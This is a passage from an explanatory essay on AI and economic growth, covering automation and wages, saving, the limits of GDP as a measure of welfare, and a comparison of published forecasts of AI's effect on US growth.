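The tax would also have to cover most large economies, or firms could move their robots abroad and export the products back. The tax's effect on growth reverses if owners do most of the saving. *Automation, Economic Growth, and the Income Distribution in a Two‐Class Economy* (Ogawa, Hagiwara and colleagues, 2025) finds that a robot tax on capitalists narrows the income gap but slows growth.

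### Code that outlasts its programmers

Software can have a similar effect without robots. A programmer's code may stay useful after she retires and compete with the code that younger programmers write. This is closer to automated discovery than a factory robot is, because the lasting product of intellectual work replaces the people who do that work.

Suppose firms produce goods with machines (a weight of 1/3) and code (a weight of 2/3). Each generation has the same number of programmers, who save 37.5% of their pay. At first, code becomes useless within a generation. Then a new technology keeps 30% of it useful for the next generation, 9% for the one after that, and so on. If everyone foresees the consequences, wages and output develop like this:

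| Generation | Wages | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 115 | 100 |
| 2 | 94 | 108 |
| 3 | 84 | 104 |
| 4 | 79 | 100 |
| Long run | 76 | 98 |

The first generation of programmers benefits because its code is worth more. The second has more code to work with, so output rises, but each new piece of code is worth less and wages fall. Lower wages reduce saving, and savers now also spend about 40% of their money on old code instead of new machines. In the long run, the economy has 43% more code but less than half as many machines.

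Long-run output and wages depend on how long code lasts. If half of the code stays useful for the next generation, long-run output is 3% higher than at the start. If 70% does, output is 20% higher. Wages fall by 43% in the first case and 62% in the second, so the gains go to the people who own the code.

A fairly small transfer would prevent the decline. In the 30% case, taking 4% of what retirees receive from their machines and code and giving it to the young would bring output back to 100. Sachs and colleagues similarly conclude that, with robots, policies that redistribute income between generations can ensure that every generation gains.

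The comparison with discovery is limited because code in this example is scarce and savers have to buy it. In Jones's models, everyone can use an old idea at once, so nobody needs to give up machines to keep it. A proof or a drug design that anyone can use would not crowd out investment in this way. The example also doesn't allow old code to help programmers write better code.

### Falling output in competitive markets

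Lower wages can also reduce output directly, because people may decide to work less. This can happen even if markets are perfectly competitive and no one changes how much they save.

In a model economy with a fixed amount of capital, owners can put that capital in ordinary factories, which need workers, or in automated ones, which don't. At first, the automated factories aren't productive enough to be worth using. Once they are, owners gradually move their capital there. The workers have less equipment, so their wages fall, and some of them stop working or reduce their hours.

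The table assumes that wages and capital income each start at half of output, that people at first work half as much as they possibly could, and that nobody works for less than half of the original wage:

| Productivity of automated factories | Wage | Hours worked | Output | Output if hours didn't change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (just worth using) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1.2 | 83 | 80 | 93 | 102 |
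| 1.4 | 71 | 60 | 91 | 106 |
| 2.0 | 50 | 0 | 100 | 125 |
| 3.0 | none | 0 | 150 | 167 |

Output falls by up to 9% and recovers only once nobody works. After that, better automation raises output. AI therefore causes a temporary decline in output rather than a lower long-run growth rate.

The last column shows that output would never fall if people kept working the same hours. The decline requires them to cut their hours sharply when pay falls. In the third row, a 29% wage cut reduces hours by 40%. Such a strong response seems doubtful for people who have no other income. Workers in rich countries earn far more than their great-grandparents and work *fewer* hours, which suggests that people don't always work less when pay is low. The response could be stronger if generous benefits let people live without a job, or if a minimum wage stopped firms from hiring them.

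The result also depends on the amount of capital being fixed. At the lowest point, the return on capital is 40% higher than before, which gives owners a good reason to invest more. About 12% more capital would make up for the lost output.

### Who saves in practice

The models in which saving falls depend on workers doing most of the saving, which they generally don't. Trammell and Korinek cite work by Berg and others showing that people who live mainly on capital income save a larger share of it than people who live on wages. They conclude that a shift of income from wages to capital should, if anything, speed up growth. *How Does Automation Affect Economic Growth and Income Distribution* (Sasaki, Hagiwara and colleagues, 2021) cites a study by Saez and Zucman, who found that the richest 1% of Americans save a larger share of their income than everyone else.

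Companies also save when they keep profits to pay for new equipment. In these models, this counts as saving from capital income, because the profits belong to shareholders and are never paid out as wages. An AI company can therefore build a data centre out of its profits without relying on young workers' retirement savings.

Owners don't need to save much for growth to continue. In the first example, retirees receive $4 for every dollar they invested. If they pass on 10% of this to the next generation, output settles at $3.5 million per worker instead of $2.5 million. If they pass on more than 25%, output grows forever. A quarter of $4 is the dollar they invested, so the economy keeps growing as long as each generation leaves behind more capital than it saved for its own retirement.

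Sasaki and colleagues derive a similar condition for an economy of workers and capitalists. Growth lasts if

capitalists' saving rate × return on capital > depreciation + population growth,

whatever the workers save. With a return of 12% a year before depreciation, depreciation of 5% and population growth of 1%, capitalists have to save more than half of their income. At 60%, their wealth per person grows by 1.2% a year, and output per person eventually grows at the same rate. Saving half of one's income is a lot for a family but not for a billionaire or a fast-growing company. If automation raises the return to 20%, 30% is enough.

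An economy is unlikely to suffer from a shortage of saving and from weak demand at the same time, because owners would have to spend almost all of their income to cause the first and save most of it to cause the second. Judging by how much the rich save, weak demand is more likely.

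## Why measured GDP can slow while discovery continues

In the models so far, output itself grows more slowly. But economists measure output with real GDP, and its growth can fall even while an economy makes ever more of its old products and invents new ones. Trammell (2026) argues in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* that this could happen even if machines did all the work. AI would then slow measured growth while making people better off.

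### How statisticians calculate growth

There is no natural way to add tonnes of wheat to hours of computing. Statisticians therefore take the growth of each good's quantity and weight it by the good's current share of spending:

real GDP growth = s₁ × g₁ + s₂ × g₂ + …

where s is a good's share of spending and g is the growth rate of its quantity. A good whose output grows by 40% a year adds 4 percentage points to growth if it accounts for 10% of spending. Once falling prices have cut that share to 2%, the same 40% adds only 0.8 points.

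This can happen quickly. If the good's price falls by 35% a year and total spending grows by 4%, the good's share of spending drops from 10% to 2% in about 12 years. By then, people use 57 times as much of the good as they did at the start. If everything else grows by 2% a year, GDP growth falls from 5.8% to 2.8%, even though no industry is growing more slowly.

The shares have to be current because old prices give absurd results. Whelan (2000), in *A Guide to the Use of Chain Aggregated NIPA Data*, calculated that the US economy grew by 4.5% in 1998 at 1995 prices, but by 37.4% at 1970 prices. Computing power was so expensive in 1970 that using that year's prices assigns an enormous value to the extra computers of 1998.

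Until 1996, US statisticians valued all output at the prices of a single year. They now compare each year with the one before and link the results into a chain. *Estimating Methods*, from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis handbook, gives an example in which apple sales rise from 10 to 20 while orange sales fall from 30 to 20. Fruit output grows by 20% at the first year's prices but by only 6% at the second year's, when oranges cost more relative to apples. The official method takes the geometric mean of the two growth ratios, 1.20 and 1.06, which gives growth of about 13%.

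AI's measured contribution to growth can depend heavily on which year's prices are used, even when the two years are adjacent. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, estimate that US AI output, adjusted for quality, grew by more than 2,000% a year in 2024 and 2025, while spending on AI computing grew by more than 140%. An industry with those growth rates that starts at 0.1% of GDP would add about 2 percentage points to GDP growth at the first year's prices, 0.2 points at the second year's and 1.1 points by the official method. Its share of spending is still rising, so for now it raises measured growth.

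### How new goods can slow growth

Trammell starts with an economy that produces only food. Food output and GDP both grow by 5% a year. Then somebody invents string quartets, whose number grows by 1% a year once they are established. People can get only so much satisfaction from any one good in a day, so as food becomes plentiful, they spend a growing share of their money on music. GDP growth is an average of 5% and 1%, weighted by spending, so it falls towards 1%.

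Suppose that whenever food output doubles relative to music output, spending on food halves relative to spending on music. If food starts with half of all spending, its share falls to 12.5% after 50 years and 2% after a century, while GDP growth falls from 3% to 1.5% and then to 1.1%.

People in this economy have as much food as they would have had without the quartets, and they also have the music. Yet their GDP is lower, and the gap keeps widening. If the quartets disappeared, GDP would fall further, and the economy would have a lower real GDP than one that had never had quartets, despite having exactly the same food.

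GDP is an unreliable guide because people have different tastes and the rich divide their spending among goods differently from the poor. A billionaire spends a much smaller share of their budget on food than someone who is starving, and everyone's spending shifts as new goods appear.

Full automation doesn't remove the problem. Take an economy that grows by 2% a year until machines take over all work, after which the output of every existing good grows by 30% a year. The machines also make new goods possible, but the output of these grows by only 1% a year. GDP growth then depends on where people spend their money:

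| Share of spending on old goods | GDP growth |
|---|---|
| 100% | 30% |
| 50% | 15.5% |
| 10% | 3.9% |
| 3% | 1.9% |

In the last row, measured growth is lower than before automation, even though output of old goods is growing 15 times as fast. In the models of weak links, slow tasks that only people can do also come to dominate costs. Here, machines can do everything, and the slow goods are ones that wouldn't exist without the new technology.

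Trammell gives two reasons why output of new goods might grow slowly. If the same number of researchers have to improve twice as many goods, each good improves half as fast. Producers also learn by making things, so they learn slowly when a new good is still expensive and they make few units of it.

In his most extreme example, every good eventually becomes free and unlimited. Digital copies of the *Canterbury Tales* have already reached that point, and readers spend their money on new books instead. If people start buying each good 200 years before it becomes free, the equations give these figures:

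| Time until the good is free | Growth of its quantity | Spending on it (average good = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 1.4% a year | 1.39 |
| 10 years | 3.3% a year | 0.60 |
| 1 year | 19% a year | 0.11 |

Growth multiplied by spending is about 2% in every row, so GDP grows by a constant 2% a year while the output of one good after another becomes infinite. *Non-Exponential Growth Theory* (Horii, 2023) also aims to explain why GDP growth is so stable, using a model in which a constant number of new goods appears each year.

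### How likely is this?

These examples show that measured growth could stay low after full automation, but not that it will. The result depends on output of new goods growing more slowly than output of old ones. Output of some new goods, such as semiconductors, has grown much faster than average, and goods like that would raise GDP growth. It is also unclear why anything would stay scarce for long if robots can build whatever people want, including more robots. A single slow-growing good wouldn't be enough to keep growth low, because machines would eventually get better at making it. New slow-growing goods would have to keep appearing, and people would have to keep spending most of their money on them.

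Trammell takes seriously the opposing argument that robots doing everything people do 100 times as fast could get through the next thousand years of inventions in ten years. Once everything is automated, his central guess is that growth will be a million to ten million times as fast as today's, though he thinks it could also be slower than today's. He gives about a one in three chance that something in fixed supply, such as natural beaches or the human touch, limits growth before its rate has risen tenfold. Overall, he thinks growth will probably speed up, but he puts the odds that it never exceeds ten times its current rate at about even.

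A common defence of GDP is that it has tracked living standards well in practice. People are usually better off in countries with a higher GDP, in booms rather than recessions, and in later decades. Trammell accepts this, but points out that these comparisons are between places or dates within a single history. Suppose one possible future has two goods and GDP growth of 2.5% a year, while another has the same two goods plus three slower-growing ones and GDP growth of 1%. The second future is better, but within either one, people would still be better off in richer countries and later decades.

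Another defence is that GDP is supposed to measure production, not welfare. Trammell and Jones, whose *When GDP Misleads* (2026) also uses the example of food and string quartets, reject this defence in their slides. They seem right, because an economy that makes the same amount of food and also performs music is producing more by any ordinary standard.

### Large gains that GDP misses, or small gains

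Slow GDP growth could mean that AI's discoveries help people a great deal in ways GDP misses, or that they don't help much. Trammell's argument is about the first case. Nathan Rothschild, probably the richest man in the world in the 1830s, died of an infection that about $10 of antibiotics could likely cure today. A new drug like that can be worth more to someone than any amount of extra food or furniture, even if it costs so little that it barely registers in GDP.

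In the second case, AI produces many discoveries that few people want or can use. It might design materials that no manufacturer needs, or prove theorems with no practical use. Low measured GDP growth would then be accurate.

The economist Diane Coyle's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2026) touches on both cases. She objects that most economic studies of AI focus on how much more productive it will make people, and few address what the extra productivity is for. In her view, growth comes from meeting unmet human needs, so a problem that technology has already solved no longer drives it.

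Coyle's main evidence comes from earlier technologies. In the mid-19th century, people worked about three hours to pay for an hour of good reading light. By the late 20th century, it took them less than half a second. Electricity generation is now only about 2% of UK GDP, and printing is 0.5%. Coyle expects AI's share of GDP to fall in the same way once AI makes many kinds of thinking cheap. She predicts that value will shift to human relationships, trust and handmade things.

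A technology can contribute a lot before its share of GDP becomes small. Trammell cites work by Bessen showing that the GDP shares of important types of goods first rose as the goods became more abundant, and fell only when people had nearly enough of them. If AI follows this pattern, it could raise measured growth for decades before its share shrinks. Electricity's 2% share also reflects what a little more electricity is worth, not what people would lose without any.

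Coyle's separate point about needs applies more directly to automated discovery. We can infer little about growth from the number of discoveries unless we know how much people value them. She doesn't estimate how many of AI's discoveries will meet important needs, but she thinks AI could greatly speed up discovery in health, energy and materials, where unmet needs are easy to find.

### Other ways to measure the gains

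One way to tell the two cases apart is to ask people how much they would have to be paid to give something up. If GDP misses a large gain, they should demand a lot for something that costs them little. In *What is generative AI worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues did this for AI chatbots in the United States. In March 2026, people wanted an average of $124.50 to go without them for a month, up from $98 in July 2025. With 115 million users, that comes to $172 billion a year, or roughly half a percent of US GDP.

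The median was only $11.40, so a minority of people account for most of this value. In the following months the total grew because more people used chatbots, even though the value per user fell slightly. The survey also can't measure the benefits of AI's discoveries, since a patient may not know that AI helped design her medicine.

Adding free products to GDP raises measured growth only slightly. *The Progression of “Free” Digital Content to AI*, a working paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, counts media that advertising pays for and information that companies provide as marketing, including AI. This raises US growth by 0.22 percentage points a year between 2022 and 2025. The paper values this content by what it costs to provide, not by how much people enjoy it, but an omission of this size is too small to hide explosive growth in output.

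Better adjustments for quality can matter more. City Journal's *Yes, GDP Is Flawed, but in Which Direction?* (2026) describes a study in which two MIT researchers used AI to analyse millions of product listings in old Sears catalogues. They found that US consumption of goods rose 39-fold between 1900 and 1990, or about 4.2% a year, whereas existing price indexes imply a 10.3-fold rise, or about 2.6% a year. The correction is especially large before the Second World War, so it makes the later slowdown look steeper.

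These corrections help with free products and better quality, but Trammell argues that they don't solve the problem with the string quartets. Even with perfect data on every good, growth would still depend on the order in which goods appeared.

Trammell and Jones therefore propose a measure that doesn't use real GDP at all. They start with the value of a statistical life, which economists infer from what people will pay to reduce their risk of death. If workers want an extra $1,000 a year to take a job that kills one more worker in 10,000, the value is $10 million. It can rise because life has become better or because an extra dollar matters less to people who are richer. Interest rates help to separate the two, and the result is

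growth of lifetime welfare = growth of the value of life + discount rate − interest rate.

Trammell and Jones calculate that lifetime welfare in the United States grew 2.3% a year from 1940 to 2024 (6.0% + 1% − 4.7%). At that rate it became almost seven times as high, while by conventional calculations it roughly doubled. New goods are a natural explanation for the gap, and Trammell and Jones suggest that the value of life may also reflect benefits of AI that GDP misses.

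But the measure is far too imprecise to settle the question soon. An error of one percentage point in the interest rate changes estimated welfare growth by one point a year. With an interest rate 4 points above the return on Treasury bills, estimated welfare has fallen by more than half since 1940. Even in the main estimate, it has declined by 0.5% a year since 1980, which is hard to believe of a period that brought the internet and much better medicine. In *Utility Growth and the VSL*, Trammell adds that people may have become more afraid of death for other reasons, such as no longer believing in heaven.

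The results of many discoveries are probably easier to measure directly. If AI designed hundreds of new drugs, researchers could tell within a decade or two from death rates for the diseases they treat whether patients had benefited, even if the drugs were too cheap to affect GDP.

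## What the models imply for forecasts of AI's economic effects

Forecasts of annual US growth with AI range from barely more than 2% to 100%. Most forecasters agree that AI is improving fast but disagree about how much work it will take over, how soon, and what will hold the economy back afterwards.

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) derives small, large and enormous economic effects from the same equations, which makes it easy to see which assumptions matter. The Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, published the paper in September 2026.

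### How capabilities become GDP

In this model, AI's effect on productivity depends on how much human work AI can do, how much of that work people actually use it for, and how much they gain each time. Roughly,

productivity gain = labour's share of income × work AI can do × use × gain per task.

In the middle scenario for 2030, labour earns 60% of income, AI can do 30% of human work, people use it for 40% of that work, and the gain per task is 57%, or 0.45 in logarithms. Multiplying the first three figures by 0.45 gives a productivity gain of about 3%. GDP rises by more, 8.3%, because AI makes capital more profitable and the capital stock grows by 13.8%.

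| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human work AI can do | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Human work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on that work | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth (2% without AI) | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour's share of income | 59% | 56% | 45% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Korinek and colleagues don't say how likely each scenario is. They asked 10,980 US adults what they expect from AI and used their answers as inputs to the model. The median result was 5.3% growth in 2030, close to the figure in the "substantial" scenario.

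Growth in the model is slower because tasks complement one another (σ = 0.5), AI does no physical work, and office workers who lose their jobs need time to find different ones. Growth also depends heavily on the supply of capital. In the extreme scenario, GDP rises by 21% if capital is hard to add and by 43% if it is unlimited at the current return.

Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis leaves out weak consumer demand. This omission matters most in the extreme scenario, where labour's share of income falls by a quarter and nearly one in eight workers is unemployed. If owners saved their gains and firms stopped investing, growth could be far below 15%.

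### Why research barely matters in these scenarios

AI raises research effort in this model only by making GDP larger. The share of GDP that goes to research is the same with or without AI, so if GDP is 5% higher, research effort is 5% higher. Ideas then grow at most 5% faster, at about 1.75% a year instead of 1.67%. Research also gets harder at the usual rate (β = 3.1). Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas in 2030 is only 0.6% larger than it would be without AI.

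Korinek and colleagues call their innovation effects "likely a lower bound". In their model, AI is not especially good at research, and new discoveries don't improve AI. The assumed gain per task already includes any gains from AI improving itself.

By their equation, if AI had doubled research effort in mid-2026, the stock of ideas would be about 5% larger by 2030. A tenfold increase would make it about 36% larger. Discovery could therefore matter as much as automation over such a short period, but only if AI multiplied the whole research effort, including laboratory work and field trials.

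### The case for 4% to 5%

Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4% to 5% as a more reasonable baseline, though not as a forecast or an upper limit. They are very optimistic about the technology and think an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening.

One recommendation for forecasting growth is to think first about how rich people will be in 15 years. If they will be twice as rich as today, growth has to average 4.7% a year. If they will be ten times as rich, it has to average 16.6%, a rate that would make them 100 times as rich after 30 years. Growth is now about 2%, so if it climbs steadily, even a doubling in 15 years requires growth of more than 7% by the end.

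Moll and Imas accept that growth theory allows much higher rates. They show this with a textbook model in which machines replace workers. In their view, though, double-digit growth requires five assumptions to hold together:

- Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the things machines produce. They don't shift their spending to messy jobs, services that depend on human relationships, or goods made from scarce materials.
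- Somebody buys the output, and firms invest to produce it.
- Cyberattacks that use AI don't destroy much economic value.
- Technology grows explosively because AI automates research.

Slow automation and a shift in spending are the strongest objections, because each could hold growth down for decades. Cyberattacks are a weaker objection. An attack that destroys 3% of output once lowers the level of output but not its later growth rate. Cyberattacks would take 3 percentage points off growth every year for a decade only if the damage kept rising until it reached about a quarter of output.

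Growth can reach double digits for a few years without the fifth assumption. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, growth exceeds 15% even though AI raises the growth rate of ideas by only 0.35 percentage points.

The five assumptions also depend on one another. An AI that could automate the whole economy could probably automate research as well, and would leave fewer messy jobs for people. If each assumption had a 70% chance of holding, the chance of all five holding would therefore be higher than 17%, which is what it would be if they were independent.

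Moll and Imas have bet that US GDP per person will grow by less than 15% in every year through 2033. If growth peaked at 12%, they would win the bet but still be wrong about the baseline.

### The case for double-digit growth

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that AI could push growth to about 10% to 15% a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in his essay *Situational Awareness* that growth could reach 30% or more in the coming decade. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advises people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s. Moll and Imas read this as growth of 100% a year, although doubling every five years would require growth of only about 15% a year.

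The main argument is that AI could become a general substitute for human labour. Anthropic argues this in a policy paper and says AI could then bring growth "on a scale the modern world hasn't seen". Aschenbrenner expects AI to automate AI research first, producing much better systems that then solve robotics and speed up other research. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, which presents the three scenarios to the public, also says that self-improving AI would probably drive the extreme one. The economic model can't be used to test that claim because it takes AI's improvement as given.

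A model in *AI and explosive growth redux*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, supports the general argument. In that model, growth may exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of economically useful tasks, though growth above 30% requires 50% to 70%. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, 30% of human work is done with AI and growth is about 15%. The two models' estimates of what such automation would do differ much less than forecasters' estimates of when it will happen.

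Amodei's figure therefore matches only the most extreme scenario that his company's institute published. Moll and Imas suspect that people in AI extrapolate from their immediate surroundings, and that motivated reasoning or the elegance of growth theory may also influence their forecasts. Software is a poor guide to the rest of the economy because it needs few physical inputs and computers can often check the results. Still, people who work on AI may be the first to notice that the historical pace of automation no longer applies.

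### Forecasts from 2023 and 2024

Early forecasts differed widely. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists a March 2023 estimate from Goldman Sachs that AI would add 1.5 percentage points to annual growth, and a May 2023 estimate of 2.8 points from Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek.

Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) reached a much lower figure. He estimated that firms would profitably use AI for just under 5% of tasks within ten years and save about 14% of the cost of each. That would raise productivity by about 0.7% in total, or less than 0.1% a year. He left out AI's effect on science because he didn't expect it to matter much within a decade.

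In reply, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel's *AI and Growth: Where Do We Stand?* (2024) applied Acemoglu's formula to a wider range of evidence and found a median gain of about 0.7 percentage points a year, ten times his estimate. They also compared AI with electricity and information technology, and got 0.8 to 1.3 points a year. Both sides used the same formula, but they disagreed about how many tasks AI could do, how soon firms would use it and how much they would save.

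Since then, AI has improved far more than most people expected in 2024, and its use has grown. Korinek and colleagues estimate that by mid-2026 AI could do 14% of human work and that people used it for about a tenth of that, or 1.4% of all human work. This is already almost a third of what Acemoglu expected after ten years, although the two measures aren't exactly comparable. His estimate now looks too low, unless AI use soon levels off or the savings per task are much smaller than he assumed. Growth figures can't settle this yet, because both forecasts run to about 2034.

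### What each forecast assumes

| Forecast | Horizon | Share of work automated or done with AI | Research | Brakes included | Brakes left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu: productivity +0.7% in total | 10 years | About 5% | Left out | Few suitable tasks, slow adoption | Weak demand |
| Aghion and Bunel: +0.7 points a year | 10 years | Range of estimates | Left out of the calculation | Suitable tasks, adoption | Market power |
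| Korinek and colleagues: growth of 2.4%, 5.4% or 15.4% | 2030 | 4%, 12% or 30% | Grows with GDP, β about 3 | Weak links, physical work, slow job changes | Weak demand |
| Moll and Imas: growth of 4–5% | 10–15 years | No figure | Explosive progress unlikely | Slow automation, human services, weak demand, cyberattacks | Size of each brake |
| Jones and Tonetti: growth of 2.5% | 2075 | 1.7% of remaining human tasks a year | Machines improve with ideas, β = 3 | Weak links | Weak demand |
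| Davidson and colleagues: singularity | 6 years | All software research, 5% of other research | Fields improve one another | Diminishing returns | Final limits on technology |
| Aschenbrenner: growth of 30% or more | About 10 years | Most work eventually | AI automates AI research first | Bottlenecks, without a growth model | Weak demand |

None of the models behind these figures includes a shortage of demand. Moll and Imas consider one but don't estimate its size. Most of the forecasts also leave out the ways AI could reduce how much people learn or weaken the incentive to innovate.

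### Growth and productivity so far

US GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2% in the second, according to the BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Investment, consumer spending and government spending all rose.

In *Productivity and Costs* (2026), the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that productivity, or output per hour, in businesses outside farming rose at an annual rate of 4.9%, the most since 2020. Over the past year, however, it rose by only 2.4%, and an earlier release, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, put the figure lower. Productivity has grown by 2.3% a year since late 2019, faster than the 1.5% of the previous business cycle but almost the same as the average of 2.2% since 1947.

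AI's achievements in 2026 are far more dramatic. AI systems proved long-standing mathematical conjectures and often finished programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Moll and Imas cite OpenAI's solution of a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, as evidence of the explosion in capabilities.

This contrast is very weak evidence about whether AI will eventually speed up growth. If people do 1.4% of human work with AI, the formula in Korinek and colleagues' paper implies that AI has raised productivity by only about 0.3% so far. This is true in all three scenarios, because they start from nearly the same position in mid-2026 and diverge mostly after 2027. Even someone certain of the extreme scenario should therefore expect today's productivity figures to look ordinary.

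In *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers*, Messer (2026), who runs an AI company, argues that AI's economic gains will come after a delay. He compares the present with 1987, when the economist Robert Solow remarked that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Productivity growth took about another decade to pick up. One explanation is that firms first have to spend time and money reorganising their work, and the benefits come later. Messer expects AI to take five to eight years, compared with 15 for computers.

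Computers are a less encouraging precedent than their delayed productivity gains suggest, because US productivity growth slowed again after 2005. The same history therefore supports forecasting both a delay in AI's effects and a return to slow growth. Jones and Tonetti's simulated paths also stay close together for decades before some explode and others stagnate.

The way GDP is measured adds to the uncertainty. The IMF's *AI Can Lift Global Growth* (2026) explains that GDP can overstate AI's immediate contribution because it counts heavy spending on data centres. GDP can also understate AI's wider benefits, partly because companies record much of the cost of training models and preparing data as a current expense instead of an investment.

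### Common errors in reading the models

Forecasters can mistake a one-time rise in the level of GDP for a lasting rise in its growth rate. In the substantial scenario, AI raises GDP by 8.3% by 2030, which adds more than 2 percentage points a year to growth from mid-2026. If AI then stopped spreading and improving, growth would return to about 2%. The same gain spread over 15 years would add only about half a point a year. In an economy the size of the United States, the gain would still be worth more than $2 trillion a year, so a forecaster can expect AI to be very valuable without expecting a lasting rise in growth.

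A short burst of growth can be mistaken for a trend because quarterly growth is extremely uneven. A chart in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) shows annual rates of 0.1% in the first quarter of 2025, 4% in the second and 0.2% in the last. *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”* (Chinn, 2026) reports an estimate of 2.9% for the fourth quarter of 2026, well below the third.

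Building data centres can cause a longer burst of growth. If spending on them rises from 1% to 2% of GDP in a year, it adds about a percentage point to that year's growth, minus whatever is spent on imported chips. If spending then stays at 2%, it directly adds nothing more to growth, even though the country is still building as many data centres as before. Later growth depends on how much useful work those data centres do.

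Even growth of 15% could be temporary. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, AI takes over 13% of human work in the year to 2030. If the scenario's curves continued after that, AI would take over only about 5% in the year to 2033 and just over 1% in the year to 2035, because hardly any office work would be left to automate. Growth would peak in the early 2030s and then decline, unless robots began to take over physical work. The paper stops at 2030 largely because it doesn't model robots.

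It is a mistake to read a model's long-run growth rate as a ten-year forecast. Without AI, the semi-endogenous model reaches its long-run rate of 0.32% a year only after many decades, so using that rate for 2036 would make the forecast too low. The same mistake can make a forecast too high. In a scenario from Jones and Tonetti, growth eventually reaches 19% a year, but only long after 2075, when it is still 2.5%.

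Korinek and colleagues' paper shows the same gap between the near future and the long run. A permanent rise in research effort as large as the one in their extreme scenario would eventually make the stock of ideas about 10% larger, but only 0.6% of that increase would occur by 2030.

### Observations that should change a forecast

Surveys of AI use will probably be informative sooner than GDP. In Korinek and colleagues' scenarios, the share of human work done with AI rises from 1.4% in mid-2026 to about 2.2% (modest), 3.9% (substantial) or 7.5% (extreme) at the start of 2028. Forecasters who see 7% should expect much faster growth by 2030. If use stays near 2% while AI keeps improving, something other than capability is limiting adoption, and forecasters should lower their growth forecasts.

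Time saved on single tasks can be a misleading measure of how much AI raises output. A lawyer who drafts a contract twice as fast adds little to output if the client still waits a month for a signature. Firms that use AI heavily should eventually produce more per worker than similar firms that don't. If no such difference appears after several years, the time saved on individual tasks probably isn't raising the output of the business as a whole.

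Progress in construction, care and other physical work should raise growth forecasts more than another famous proof by AI. These tasks are the most likely to become weak links, and more than a third of US workers are in occupations that AI doesn't affect in Korinek and colleagues' scenarios. If the cost of building a house or caring for a patient fell, that would show that machines were overcoming the limits that keep growth low in many of the models. If people instead spend a growing share of their income on housing and care because they stay expensive, growth will probably be slower.

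Long-run forecasts should depend on whether research results keep up with research effort. Suppose AI multiplies the research effort in drug development by ten. If the number of effective new drugs each year jumps and then drops back while effort stays high, drug discovery is getting harder for AI, much as it did for people. If the number keeps rising at the same level of effort, β for AI may be lower than the human estimates, and the forecasts should go up. Finding out will take years because drug trials are slow.

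Labour's share of income is harder to interpret. According to the BLS, it fell to 52.7% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. In the substantial scenario it falls by about a percentage point a year, although the paper uses a different measure that starts at 60%. A decline that fast would suggest rapid automation. It would be a reason to expect faster growth if investment were also rising, but if goods were going unsold, factories were idle and interest rates were near zero, it would be the best evidence so far for the models in which weak demand slows growth.

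Several years of fast productivity growth should raise forecasts for the next few years, but they won't show that growth has changed permanently. The rise in productivity growth that followed the spread of computers lasted about ten years. If growth is still well above 2% a decade after AI's share of work stops rising, AI has probably had a growth effect.
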